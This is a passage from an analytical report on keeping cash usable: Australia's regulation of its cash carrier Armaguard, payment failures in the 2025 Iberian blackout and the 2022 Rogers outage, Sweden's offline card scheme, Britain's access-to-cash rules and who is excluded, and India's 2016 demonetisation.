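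The eight customers wanted to replace these payments with an independent pricing model, a formula that would cover Armaguard's efficient costs and give it a reasonable return, much as regulators set prices for other monopolies. The formula was also meant to keep cash services affordable for small businesses in remote areas. The consultancy Deloitte settled the final terms on 7 July 2026, and the eight accepted them although their costs would rise significantly. Two weeks later, Armaguard had still not lodged the final application for ACCC approval. The banking association blamed Armaguard for the delay, though it represents four of the companies that were paying.

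A formula of this kind can set a price that covers the cost of 20 stops where there used to be 40, but the 20 remaining customers may still leave because of that price.

### A duty to accept cash, for groceries and fuel

The government's first legal measure has required most grocery and fuel retailers, since 1 January 2026, to accept cash for in-person purchases of A$500 or less between 7am and 9pm. Treasury (2025) exempted businesses with a turnover below A$10 million, unless they share a trademark with a larger retailer. In an example from the ACCC, 150 small supermarkets that trade under a name licensed from a bigger company must all take cash. Penalties began on 1 July, after retailers had six months to prepare.

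The case for acting early is the same as in Sweden. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Cash Acceptance Mandate*, a summary of the official assessment, lists as an advantage that most of these retailers already have the equipment, which avoids the cost of refitting them later. Treasury estimated that handling cash would cost all the businesses covered an extra A$14.2 million to A$28.4 million a year. Fuel retailers that had stopped taking cash would also pay A$5.8 million, mainly to install terminals. The mandate would help the roughly 1.5 million Australians who use cash for at least 80 per cent of their in-person purchases. The government considered including more kinds of shop but concluded that this would increase costs more than benefits. The office rated the assessment "adequate" and would have liked more figures on both costs and benefits.

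Fuel retailers found the duty awkward. Their trade body, ACAPMA (2026), had campaigned for a more practical version and urged members who were having trouble to apply for exemptions before the penalties began. The ACCC exempted 50 Ampol sites for five years and four Petro National sites for ten, although the rule itself runs for three years, according to CommBank's *The new cash mandate rules for fuel and grocery retailers explained* (2026).

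The duty probably slows Armaguard's loss of customers in two trades. It also weakens those customers' bargaining position, because a supermarket that must take cash has to get it to a bank and can no longer threaten to go cashless if Armaguard's price is too high. That made some control over Armaguard's prices more urgent.

### What the Cash Distribution Framework Act allows

The regulators had considered two gentler options in 2025. Doing nothing would have left them with little power to prepare for a failure or respond to one. An industry code might have improved planning, but it would have given the regulators few ways to intervene and relied on companies whose commercial interests were part of the problem.

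Parliament passed the new law on 20 August 2026. In *Cash distribution services regulation passes the Parliament* (2026), Treasury presents it as a companion to the duty on shops. The Reserve Bank of Australia designated Armaguard on 3 September (*Designation of Linfox Armaguard Pty Ltd under the Cash Distribution Framework Act*), the same month Armaguard's undertaking was due to expire. Two months later, the bank also designated a subsidiary, Prosegur Australia (*Designation of Prosegur Australia Pty Ltd under the Cash Distribution Framework Act*, 2026).

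Designation brings Armaguard under the Act, which gives the ACCC powers over its ordinary business and the Reserve Bank powers to deal with its possible failure. It doesn't give the Reserve Bank control of the company. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Cash Distribution Framework Act 2026* describes both sets of powers. Armaguard must negotiate with customers in good faith and submit standard terms to the ACCC for approval. If Armaguard and a customer can't agree, either may ask for an arbitrator. The ACCC can also set standards for how often, how fast and where Armaguard delivers. During a 24-month transitional period, it can direct Armaguard to serve a customer on stated terms, including the price.

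Before any crisis, the Reserve Bank can demand information, check whether Armaguard has workable plans for trouble and order it to improve them. If things get worse, the bank can move to resolution, a term from banking law for handling a failing firm so that its essential services continue. The triggers for resolution include a threat to the company's finances and the actual or likely loss of a critical service.

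If Armaguard's directors decide the company can't go on, they must give the Reserve Bank seven days' notice before they appoint an administrator, unless the bank agrees to less. During that week, the bank can appoint a statutory manager to run the company. Lenders then generally can't seize the vans, and suppliers can't cancel their contracts merely because the bank has stepped in. With a minister's consent, the bank can transfer the company's shares or business to someone else, even if Armaguard's contracts forbid it.

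The one large restriction is that the bank may not use its resolution powers in a way that worsens employees' entitlements or brings in replacements to do the same work on poorer terms. A new manager would therefore inherit much of the labour cost that helped make the routes unprofitable.

These powers keep the same depots and vans working under different control. Changing supplier is normally the easiest form of reversal, but it isn't available in the usual sense because the carrier's main competitor is now its subsidiary.

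### Objections from small carriers and from Armaguard

The Council of Financial Regulators and the ACCC first proposed that every company in cash distribution should register and report basic facts about itself. They dropped the idea after several respondents to the consultation said the paperwork would weigh too heavily on small carriers. Under the revised plan, only designated companies have continuing duties, although regulators can still ask others for information. This seems a fair way to limit costs for small carriers, but the register would have shown how big each one was and which areas it served, which a regulator would want to know if Armaguard stopped operating.

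The Act could also help small carriers. Some of them pick up and drop off cash at larger companies' depots, and building their own would rarely make sense. Armaguard's undertaking set rules for access to its depots, but only until September 2026. The Act lets the ACCC oversee the terms of access and allows disputes to go to arbitration. One respondent worried that designation might discourage other carriers from growing, because they would fear coming under the same rules. That is possible, though a carrier would have to become very important to the system before those rules applied to it.

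The smaller banks supported the law but worried about what they would pay. Martin reports in *Customer-owned banks and major banks unite behind cash distribution bill* that they had not yet been able to assess the pricing model. They also wanted to take disputes to arbitration jointly, because a small bank could hardly afford to do so alone.

Armaguard objected most strongly. Its executive chairman, Peter Fox, told the Senate committee that the company had lost around A$130 million in recent years. Johnson's opinion column *Former ACTU leader Bill Kelty highlights how Labor has become socialist*, which sides with Fox, reports that he called the bill "nationalisation by stealth". Fox complained that the state would force a loss-making company to provide unprofitable services and then take control when it struggled. Kelty, an Armaguard director, attacked the idea of setting aside A$400 million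 of public money, which he said would in effect subsidise the major banks and supermarkets.

Maguire (2026) reports in *Linfox Armaguard urges delay to Australian cash-distribution bill* that Armaguard wanted Parliament to delay the bill until the new commercial prices were in place. Treasury and the Reserve Bank answered that the crisis powers were a last resort to prevent disruption, not a means of taking over the company. The ACCC added that its part of the bill would let Armaguard recover efficient costs and keep investing.

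Fox has a point about unprofitable routes. If the ACCC requires Armaguard to serve remote towns and holds down the price there, somebody else has to make up the difference, and Gilbert + Tobin expects that it may be city customers. But city shops outside the grocery and fuel trades are free to stop taking cash, and a higher charge gives them another reason to. Fox's case for delay is weaker, because Armaguard wanted Parliament to wait for prices it had not applied for.

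The Act puts most of its duties on the carrier. Gilbert + Tobin reads the service standards as a sign that regulators expect banks and retailers not to abandon cash completely, but that expectation doesn't provide the carrier with revenue. If enough customers leave anyway, a statutory manager would face the same costs as Armaguard's present owners, and the government would have to decide whether to cover those costs.

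## The Iberian blackout and the Rogers outage: paying when digital systems stop

Sweden, Norway and Australia want to keep cash partly so that people can still pay when digital systems fail. Two recent failures give some idea of how well that might work. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for much of a day. In July 2022, the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its whole network, which stopped the country's debit cards even though the power stayed on.

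### How payments failed on 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official inquiry, many factors combined to cause this, including gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting in Spain.

Most cash machines in Spain stopped within minutes of the blackout. They typically have a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, long enough for an orderly shutdown, and fewer than 4 per cent have another source of power. These figures come from *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* by Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), a study from Spain's central bank. Even a machine with its own generator can't dispense cash without a network connection.

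Mobile networks took longer to fail. Small sites with little battery power began to drop out within half an hour, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*, which reports an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla. PolicyTracker's *Should we expect more resilience from mobile operators* reports that the share of connections meeting a basic speed standard fell from about 95 per cent that morning to 50 per cent by one o'clock Spanish time and 40 per cent by four. The internet company Cloudflare saw traffic in Portugal halve at once and fall by about 90 per cent within five hours.

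Most payment terminals still had power, since a typical one runs for about 24 hours on its battery in ordinary use. Spain's system for payments between banks kept running throughout, as did the European system that settles large sums, which is run from Italy and Germany. The big banks' mobile apps were working at the banks' end, but many customers had no connection to reach them. Instant transfers had a further problem late in the afternoon, when the system's main and alternative communications providers had trouble at the same time.

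Power returned in stages from the late afternoon. Power Peak Digest puts the full restoration of Spain's transmission grid at four the next morning. Estimates of how long the last areas went without power range from around 17 hours, in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), to about 22. In many areas, data connections came back two hours after the power did, so a shop could have its lights on and still be unable to take an ordinary card payment.

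### What the Banco de España measured

Cremades and colleagues compared 28 April with 7 April, the Monday three weeks earlier. They chose 7 April because payments on the two mornings had followed almost the same pattern, and because it fell outside Easter week. They compared the two days after the blackout with 22 and 23 April.

| | 28 April | 29 April | 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | −55% | +9% | +33% |
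| Cash withdrawals | −34% | +114% | +105% |
| Bizum (phone-to-phone transfers) | −75% | +78% | +132% |

The study describes the 55 per cent as a fall in the number of card transactions. In its breakdown by trade, the amount spent from noon onwards fell by the same percentage, from €757 million to €340 million.

The effect varied widely between shops. At the worst moments, card sales at small shops were more than 80 per cent below normal. Large shops made almost as many card sales as usual in the early afternoon, and some gained customers from shops that had closed. Large shops were more likely to have generators, and some could approve card payments without a connection. Spending fell by 35 per cent at large stores and food chains, compared with 63 per cent at other supermarkets and 62 per cent in restaurants.

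Online purchases fell sharply and stayed low throughout the blackout, because customers lost their internet connections and some retailers' servers had no power. The Banco de España gives no single percentage for this fall. Two Spanish banks, BBVA and CaixaBank, estimated that online spending fell by around 54 per cent, and card spending in physical shops in the affected areas by 41 to 42 per cent.

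The central bank's study has no breakdown by region and no data from the power and telecoms companies, so it can't match each fall in payments with the failure that caused it. But it concludes that the main problem was that shops couldn't sell. Without electricity they had no computers, invoicing or weighing scales, and many restaurants closed. Some of the missing 55 per cent would therefore have been lost however customers had tried to pay, even with cash.

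The 34 per cent fall in cash withdrawals probably understates how hard it was to get cash that afternoon. The figure may cover the whole day, including the hours before the blackout began at 12:33, and the whole country, including the Balearic and Canary Islands, which still had power.

### Having cash and getting it

People in those islands rushed to withdraw cash anyway. In *Keep calm and carry cash*, a study for the European Central Bank, Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) found withdrawals well above normal in the parts of Spain that the blackout spared. They suggest that residents feared the outage would spread, though some may have been taking out money before travelling to the mainland.

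Their study covers four crises: the Greek debt crisis, the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the blackout. For each, they fitted a statistical model to demand for cash before the crisis and used it to predict demand without the crisis. Their estimate of the effect is the difference between predicted and actual demand. Where they could, they improved the prediction with data from places the crisis had not affected. For the invasion, for example, they compared five euro countries near Russia or Ukraine with Spain, France, Italy and Portugal, and found that the net issue of banknotes in the first month was 36 per cent higher than expected. They estimate that the Greek crisis added about €11.2 billion to demand for cash in Greece in six months.

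The blackout analysis used withdrawals from about 4,500 Spanish cash machines. In the days after the blackout, mainland withdrawals averaged 379 on an index where 100 is a normal day, about 41 per cent above the model's prediction of 269. The increase is still clear after subtracting the withdrawals that people couldn't make on the day of the blackout. The levels are harder to interpret, because the prediction was already far above 100. The Banco de España, using different data, found that withdrawals roughly doubled.

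These figures show how much people wanted cash after the blackout, but not how many cash purchases they made during it. Faella and Zamora-Pérez infer that people spent the cash they had and then replaced it, which is plausible because 39 per cent of Spaniards kept some at home as a precaution. In another survey, 57 per cent said they used cash every day.

*On the Resilience of Payment Methods*, by Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten, provides better evidence that cash helped. It combines records of American power cuts and household spending with surveys in the United States, Spain and Sweden. Nearly half of consumers couldn't use their preferred electronic payment method during an outage. Those with more access to cash were more likely to complete their purchases, and their spending fell less.

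In normal times, having a cash machine nearby is almost as good as carrying cash, but a blackout can make that cash impossible to withdraw. During the Iberian blackout, some machines with power ran out of notes, while others held notes that nobody could get out, according to González Constán (2026) in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*. The Riksbank had warned in *Payments in Sweden 2020* (2020) that cash machines also need electricity and an internet connection. Access rules like Sweden's, which are based on distance to a withdrawal point, are therefore a poor guide to how many people could pay during a blackout.

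One remedy would be to put generators in cash machines. People in the industry told the Banco de España that this would be expensive and might create security risks in a crisis. The study suggests placing some machines in critical locations instead. Finland is looking at machines that could withstand disruption.

### Canada in July 2022: the power stayed on

The Canadian failure began at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, when staff at Rogers Communications deleted a filter while upgrading the network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the telecoms regulator, explains that the filter had limited how much routing information (directions for where to send data) reached the routers at the centre of the network. Without it, those routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost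 service, and the outage lasted until about seven the next morning.

Engineers took around 14 hours to find the cause. The system they normally used to examine faulty equipment ran over the network that had crashed. Their phones used the same network, so Rogers had to send out competitors' SIM cards for its staff to talk to each other.

Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and a popular money-transfer service, relied on Rogers. It handles nearly 25 million transactions on a day like that of the outage. Both services went down even though Interac had duplicate circuits and suppliers' promises of round-the-clock service (Interac, 2023). These precautions covered a broken circuit but not a failure of the company that supplied the circuits.

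During the Rogers outage, shops still had electricity, so they could open, and some could still take credit cards. The Logic's *Rogers leaves massive service outage unexplained* reports that one vendor's terminal at a comics convention in Montreal rejected four or five debit payments but accepted every credit card payment. Vendors whose terminals used a Rogers connection couldn't take credit cards either.

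Cash machines were unreliable too. Royal Bank of Canada said its machines were affected, according to Bloomberg's *Banks, Payments Hit as Rogers Suffers Major Network Failure in Canada*. Late that morning, Access Credit Union told customers in *Nationwide Rogers network outage impacting banking services* that transfers had restarted but cash-machine and shop payments were not going through.

Most shops would have taken banknotes. *COVID-19 has not killed merchant acceptance of cash* reports that 96 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses accepted cash in the Bank of Canada's 2023 survey. But someone at an Ottawa business told Global News that "no one is carrying cash these days", and a small-business association said some firms had lost thousands of dollars. A law requiring shops to accept cash would have changed little that day, because customers lacked cash.

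Interac decided within days of the Rogers outage to add a second telecoms company, and finished in June 2023. The banks on its network had to make the change too. Adding a supplier is a smaller change than replacing one, but it still took most of a year, even though everyone involved was apparently willing.

The review also describes how Rogers misjudged the risk of its upgrade. The company had planned seven phases and at first rated the whole process as high risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth, which included deleting the filter, to low risk, so staff could skip laboratory tests and higher approval. The earlier successes were poor evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because they had involved different changes. Organisations that hand work to AI systems in stages could easily make the same mistake.

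### How a card can work offline

Another remedy, suggested by the large Spanish shops that kept selling, is to make digital payments work without a connection. Normally a shop's terminal contacts the customer's bank, which checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud and approves the purchase. In an offline payment, the customer inserts the card and types the PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it to the bank when the connection returns, and the bank then takes the money from the customer's account.

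Spain makes limited use of offline card payments, mainly in large shops during short interruptions. Sweden has gone further. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out an agreement with banks, card networks, payment companies and retailers that should let people buy food, medicines and fuel by card during a data failure of up to seven days. The agreement took effect on 1 July 2026, the same day that grocers and pharmacies became required to accept cash.

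The chip can't check the account balance during an offline payment, so the customer may not have the money. Under the Swedish agreement, the bank that issued the card bears that risk for each purchase up to a limit of at least SEK 2,000. A second limit, stored in the chip, caps the total a customer can spend offline. It should cover at least a household's essential purchases for a week, and it resets after the next normal payment.

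Suppose a bank sets this second limit at SEK 3,000 for a customer who has SEK 400 in her account. During a long network failure she buys groceries for SEK 1,800 and petrol for SEK 900, and both payments go through. A third purchase, of SEK 500, would take her over the limit, so the chip declines it. When the connection returns, the shops get their SEK 2,700 and she is SEK 2,300 overdrawn. If she never pays it back, the bank takes the loss.

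Banks therefore issue cards without the offline function to customers they wouldn't allow an overdraft. People under 18 are the largest group of these customers, but some are adults, who will need cash or somebody else's card.

The other conditions are easier to meet, but people may still be unprepared for them. Offline payment requires a physical card and a PIN, and doesn't work by contactless or phone. Someone who has paid by phone for years may no longer carry the card or remember the PIN. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) urges households to keep both to hand. Offline payment covers petrol stations only if they have staff.

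The agreement also depends on goodwill, because its signatories "shall strive to" carry out their parts, which is weaker than a legal duty. Those parts include updating or replacing older cards whose limits are too low. The companies did get the system running on the planned date, and the Riksbank is now studying whether Swish could also work offline.

The seven days apply to failures of data communication. In a blackout, a terminal like those in Spain would last about a day in ordinary use, after which the shop would need a way to recharge it, as well as working tills. A generator at a food shop would therefore support both cash and offline card payments, and in Spain it might have saved more sales than either alone.

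### How much cash to keep at home

In *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026), the Riksbank advises households to keep SEK 1,000 in cash per adult, in several denominations, to cover a week of essential purchases. It also recommends having cards from two networks and access to Swish. According to Faella and Zamora-Pérez, authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for about 72 hours.

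These recommendations differ a good deal when converted to a daily amount per person. The Swedish card agreement treats SEK 2,000 as equivalent to €200, so SEK 1,000 is about €100. For two adults and two children, the Swedish advice comes to about €200 for a week, or €7 per person per day. If the euro amounts are meant to last 72 hours, the same family would have €280 to €400, or €23 to €33 per person per day. The Riksbank says its figure is only a benchmark and that some households will need more, which seems likely for families with children.

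| Remedy | When data connections fail | When the power fails | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | Works where shops take it | Works in shops that can open | About three days to a week on official estimates |
| A card from a second network | Works if that network still has a connection | Little help once connections fail | As long as the second network runs |
| Offline card payment in Sweden | Works for food, medicines and fuel | Works while terminals and tills have power | Up to seven days, within the card's limit |
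| Cash machine with its own power | Doesn't work | Works while it has a connection and notes | Up to 96 hours for some machines in Spain |

In *Why cash alone won't cut it*, Birch and Grosclaude argue that Europe should rely mainly on several independent electronic systems, with offline payment and some cash alongside. Grosclaude runs a company that tests and advises on payment technology, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The Canadian outage supports their argument, since credit cards worked for some people when debit cards didn't. The argument is weaker for a long blackout, because electronic systems that look independent all need electricity in the shop and usually rely on the same mobile masts.

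Cash helps only until people spend it and need more. Spain handled the resupply well. On 29 and 30 April, banks and security firms refilled the cash machines, and collected 15 per cent more cash from the central bank than on the same days a year earlier. They could draw on the central bank's 16 branches and another 42 centres around the country. Sweden would have a harder time, judging by Bankomat's months of disruption in 2025. SEK 1,000 might last a Swedish adult a week, but refilling the machines could take longer.

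## Britain: who is shut out when cash goes, and what keeping access costs

The failures in Spain and Canada left people unable to make payments for hours at a time. Some people face this problem every day because they can't use digital payments or because someone stops them from doing so. When a shop refuses cash, they can't pay there even if every digital system is working. Britain has passed a law to protect their access to cash, and Parliament has since examined whether access alone is enough.

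### Who depends on cash

Cash made up 8 per cent of British payments in 2025, down from 45 per cent in 2015, according to estimates by the banking trade body UK Finance reported in STV News' *Cash expected to make up just 4% of payments by 2035*. About 1.4 million adults, or roughly one in 40, mainly use cash for day-to-day spending. The Independent reported a figure of 1.2 million for 2024. The increase is small and may be an estimation error, but there is no sign in these figures that the heaviest users of cash are using it less, as other people are.

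Some people who use cash simply like it. The Treasury Committee's *Acceptance of cash* (2025), the report of a House of Commons inquiry, concentrates on people with less choice. Around 1.1 million adults have no bank account, according to evidence from the campaign group Positive Money, and those aged 18 to 24 are the most likely to lack one. Age UK said that past money troubles and banks' demands for identity documents keep people from having accounts. One person who couldn't get a debit account because of a poor credit rating told the committee that they couldn't use any leisure centre in their area, because each required a membership card or a payment card, and both required a bank account.

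Banks also turn people away because they worry about money laundering. In Sweden, the Riksbank wants banks to consider other ways of reducing that risk before they refuse or close an account.

Other people have an account but struggle to use it. Among Britons over 75, 37 per cent paid cash for their last purchase in a local shop, twice the average for all ages. People on low incomes told the committee that they budget by withdrawing what they can afford and seeing how much is left. Notes and coins let people with learning disabilities see a sum that would otherwise be abstract. The director of Mencap Cymru, a Welsh learning disability charity, described a man who had bought the same magazine from the same shop for years. When the shop went cashless, he didn't understand why it refused his money and became very distressed, and the police removed him.

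Victims of abuse by a partner may be able to use a card, but not safely. An abuser can find the card or read the bank statement, while cash can be hidden in several places. One survivor asked the committee how she was supposed to escape if she couldn't buy a train ticket.

### Living on cash in Malmö

Charities and campaigners had put forward most of the people who testified to the inquiry. *Kontanternas värde* ("The value of cash"; Halldenius and Petersén, 2024) gives a more systematic account of daily life on cash, based on 35 interviews in the Swedish city of Malmö in 2022 and 2023. The interviewees were 22 people who depended on cash because of poverty or social exclusion, and 13 staff and volunteers at organisations that help such people. Some of the 22 had a bank card but were afraid of losing it or making a mistake. None had BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes need for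 Swish and for most public services online.

The researchers came to see people who rely on cash as locked into a shrinking "cash bubble" of discount shops and informal services, where notes work almost like a local currency. They had expected to find people locked out of the digital economy. Someone in the bubble can buy food but can't pay the rent, because no bank counter will take the money. Homeless people who slept in their cars paid strangers a fee to buy their parking by app. A volunteer described asylum seekers who missed their booked time in the laundry room because the buses didn't take cash and they had to walk across the city with their children.

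A Ukrainian refugee, called Daryna in the study, had a payment card from the Swedish Migration Agency. Her health centre took no cash and had no card terminal, so it sent her an invoice. She couldn't pay it because her card didn't allow bank transfers, and she received a reminder with an extra charge.

The researchers studied a small group in one city and chose people who were already in difficulty, so the study is better evidence of how such troubles arise than of how common they are. Halldenius and Petersén call the result "constructed incompetence". The systems around Daryna and the others had changed, while their own ability to pay their way had not, so this isn't deskilling.

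### What the British law protects

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 made the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks' treatment of customers, responsible for the public's access to cash. The regulator's rules took effect on 18 September 2024 and apply to 14 banks and building societies that the Treasury has designated.

A planned branch closure or a request from residents sets off an assessment by LINK, which runs the cash machine network. LINK looks at the area's transport links, deprivation and number of shops, according to the Post Office's *Banking Hubs*. If it finds a significant gap, the banks must fill it, perhaps with a cash machine, a deposit service or a banking hub.

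A hub is a shared branch. Post Office staff run a counter where customers of all the major banks can withdraw and deposit cash, and the banks with the most customers nearby each send an adviser on a different day. Nine large banks own and fund Cash Access UK, the non-profit company that sets up the hubs. Opening one typically takes about 12 months, so a town could easily lose its last branch before the replacement is ready. The company sometimes opens a temporary hub to cover the gap. Peters (2026) reported in *Gorseinon's banking hub is open. Lloyds now stays until November* that Lloyds kept the last bank branch in Gorseinon, near Swansea, open until 2 November 2026, several weeks after the new hub had opened.

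When the rules began, 76 hubs were open, according to LINK. By mid-2026 there were 240, with another 40 in preparation, and the government wants 350 by the end of this parliament. Which? (2026), the consumer organisation, compares this with the 6,872 branches that banks and building societies have closed since January 2015, 69 per cent of the network. The comparison slightly understates what the hubs provide, since each serves the customers of several banks, but a customer who needs her own bank's adviser may have to wait a week.

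The banks had started funding hubs voluntarily in 2021. Nationwide, a building society that had kept most of its branches, left the arrangement two years later to serve its customers through those branches, according to Which?'s *New banking hubs announced to help cash access* (2023). Under voluntary funding, an institution that keeps its own branches has little reason to help pay to replace the branches its competitors have closed.

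Access to cash is very good by the official measure. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 99.6 per cent of people in urban areas lived within a mile of a place to withdraw cash for free at the end of 2025, and 98.1 per cent of people in rural areas lived within three miles of one. Sweden's standard is 25 kilometres (about 16 miles).

### A right to withdraw cash but none to spend it

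The Financial Conduct Authority's rules make cash available, but the regulator can't require shops to take it. British businesses may choose which payments they accept, whereas Sweden, Norway and Australia have introduced some duty to take cash.

British ministers argue that protecting access to cash also protects its acceptance, because shops are more willing to take cash if they can deposit it nearby. The Treasury Committee's *Acceptance of Cash: Government Response* (2025) cites a pilot in which 92 per cent of businesses using a hub said it made them more likely to keep accepting cash. The argument fits what is known about the cash chain, but the survey covered only businesses that used the hubs, and these had presumably already decided to take cash.

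Nobody seems to know how many places refuse cash. The government's reply relies on figures from trade bodies, which show that every large retailer that answered one survey took cash, as did 99 per cent of convenience stores. Research by LINK in late 2025 found that only 77 per cent of retailers accepted it and that 14 per cent had stopped within the past year. If both percentages refer to all retailers, acceptance fell from 91 to 77 per cent in 12 months. But LINK's *More than half of UK shoppers say businesses are encouraging cash payments* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of people had recently visited a business that encouraged cash, most often a small one.

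The kind of business probably explains part of the disagreement. Asian Trader reported that cash still accounted for 40 per cent of convenience stores' sales by value in March 2025, so those shops have a strong reason to accept it. Witnesses to the inquiry complained more about car parks, trains and leisure centres.

The committee said that a duty to accept cash might become necessary but did not recommend one. It asked the Treasury to report every year on cash acceptance, to say what level it would consider tolerable, and to judge publicly every five years whether the system was treating people fairly. The Post Office's banking director had warned the MPs that making businesses take cash again after they had stopped could be expensive. Sweden already has this hysteresis problem. The minister, Emma Reynolds, said that the government could not focus on access to cash "and then do a risk assessment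 of a cashless society". This was a weak reason to refuse an assessment, because the government can plan for a cashless society without favouring one.

In its reply, the government rejected both the annual report and the five-yearly judgement, saying it already monitored the evidence continuously. It pointed to a Bank of England survey in which only 6 per cent of people who had come across a cash-free shop went without what they wanted. Another 8 per cent had to go to a different shop, so about one in seven couldn't buy what they wanted in the cash-free shop.

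The government went further on 16 November, when it promised to legislate to protect in-person banking services, on which more than three million adults regularly rely (HM Treasury, *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking*, 2026). The share of people living within three miles of a large bank's branch had fallen from 87 per cent in 2022 to 79.6 per cent in 2025. The promised law should help people open accounts and sort out problems, but it won't require car parks to accept coins.

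### The case against doing more

The cost per transaction rises as fewer people use a hub. Suppose a hub costs £200,000 a year to run (an invented figure). Which? quotes Cash Access UK's chief executive as saying that hubs average over 150 transactions a day. At 150 each weekday, that is 39,000 a year, or about £5 per transaction. UK Finance expects the number of cash payments to halve by 2035, and if hub transactions also halved, each would cost more than £10. Bank customers collectively pay for this in the end, including those who never use a hub.

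The committee couldn't establish whether cash costs shops more than cards do. Mastercard put the cost of accepting a £50 payment at £1.20 by card and £1.75 in cash. The British Retail Consortium, whose members want lower card fees, put cash at 0.20 per cent of sales and debit cards at 0.27 per cent. Both sets of figures favour the organisations that supplied them. Responding to the inquiry, the independent retailers' association Bira (2025) insisted that any decision on a duty take small shops into account.

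The cost of keeping cash available is a good reason to share bank branches and exempt some businesses, but it is a poor reason to leave people with no way to pay. Exclusion also costs people money. One campaign group cited an estimate that people without bank accounts pay £485 a year more than others for essential goods and services.

Cash also makes it easier to hide income and the proceeds of crime, which Halldenius and Petersén don't dispute. A duty to accept it for small purchases would add little to that risk, and Norway and Australia both set an upper limit. Some people depend on cash because banks, in trying to stop financial crime, refuse accounts to those they consider risky.

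The most appealing alternative is to help people go digital, which would help many but not everyone. The British government plans to widen access to devices and teach digital skills, and Treasury officials and Mastercard both suggested prepaid cards for people who struggle with ordinary ones. The Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, the 2026 study by Richard Lloyd that led to the promised law, also says that better online and telephone banking could reduce the need for branches. But Age UK told the committee that many older people will never learn to manage money online, however much help they get. Daryna already had something close to a prepaid card, and an abuser can take one as easily as any other card.

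Survivors of abuse also objected to requiring only a few kinds of shop to take cash, as Sweden and Australia have chosen to do. One survivor said that "perpetrators are going to start learning where those places are". A duty on grocers might be enough for a pensioner but still leave a survivor exposed.

### Why exclusion gives little warning

A leisure centre with 1,000 customers might have 25 who mainly use cash, the same share as in the adult population. If it goes cashless and loses all 25, its income falls by about 2.5 per cent, or by less if they are poorer than average and spend less. A rainy month could easily reduce income by as much, and the accounts don't show who stopped coming. The other 975 customers may notice only a shorter queue, though their choice to pay mainly by other means made the change worthwhile.

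The business's loss is also a bad measure of the customer's loss. A railway company that turns away a passenger with banknotes loses the profit on one ticket, whether she was going shopping or leaving a violent partner. Competition can partly correct this where a street has several cafés and one of them wants customers who pay cash, but a town usually has only one theatre, as Mencap Cymru's director pointed out.

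Surveys can miss the harm as well. Someone who goes only to shops she knows take cash has no refusal to report. The Independent Review found that relatives, friends and carers hide much of the need for in-person banking by doing it on others' behalf, and that vulnerable people may not want to tell a bank about their difficulties. In Malmö, shame kept some people from asking for help, and they struggled most with the question of what would make things better.

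An organisation that plans to reverse a handoff if enough people complain may therefore wait far too long. British banks have closed around 15,000 branches since the 1980s, and an official review concluded only in late 2026 that the harm was widespread and recurring. A benefits office that let an AI system answer its enquiries could make the same mistake if it judged the change by average satisfaction, because the few claimants the system couldn't understand would hardly affect the average.

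Finding such people takes deliberate effort. The Treasury Committee held two private meetings, one with people who rely on cash and one with survivors of economic abuse. At the second, a mother described how her abuser controlled the account for cashless school meals, so her daughters went hungry. The school hadn't recognised this as a safeguarding problem and made no effort to let her pay another way.

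## India and Nigeria: cash withdrawn by order and then restored

In Sweden, Norway and Britain, cash use declined over many years without any government order. In India in 2016 and Nigeria in early 2023, the authorities cancelled or withdrew most of the usable banknotes within hours or weeks. Shops still had tills and were used to taking cash, and banks still had the vaults and branches to distribute it. Cash returned in both countries much faster than anyone expects it to in Sweden.

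### India cancels 86 per cent of its currency

At 8:15 pm on 8 November 2016, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that the country's two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about US$7.50 and $15, made up 86 per cent of the currency by value. People had until the end of December to deposit them in a bank.

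The government wanted to expose untaxed wealth and remove forgeries, so it kept the plan secret. The secrecy stopped the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, from printing enough replacement notes in advance. Usable currency fell by 75 per cent overnight, according to *Cash and the Economy* by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues. At first, people could withdraw only 2,000 rupees a day from a cash machine, though they could still spend the money in their accounts by card or cheque.

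Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the economic damage from the withdrawal by comparing districts. New notes reached the public through about 4,000 currency chests, which are stores of central-bank notes inside commercial banks, and some districts received them much sooner than others. For each district, the researchers divided the value of usable notes by the value of all notes before the order. In December, the median district had 42 per cent of its earlier total. A district that began with 100 rupees, 89 of them in cancelled notes, would be at that level if it had received 31 rupees in new notes.

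They then used a survey of about 110,000 adults a month to track employment in each district, and satellite images to track how brightly the district was lit at night. Both fell further where fewer notes had arrived. The difference in output between badly and mildly affected districts was around 4 percentage points. Across all districts, they estimate that the shortage reduced economic activity by at least 3 per cent in November and December, which lowered growth for the quarter by at least 2 percentage points. They call this a minimum because a district short of cash also buys less from its neighbours, and comparing the two misses that loss.

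The estimate is fairly convincing because the central bank seems to have sent out the first notes without knowing which districts needed them most, and the districts had been developing similarly before November. Official GDP figures show no clear effect, but statisticians estimate informal business mostly from data on formal firms, and about 81 per cent of Indian workers are in the informal sector.

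A 3 per cent loss is also small compared with the loss of more than half the notes. People paid by card or phone, bought on credit or persuaded shops to take the old notes.

### How long India took to recover

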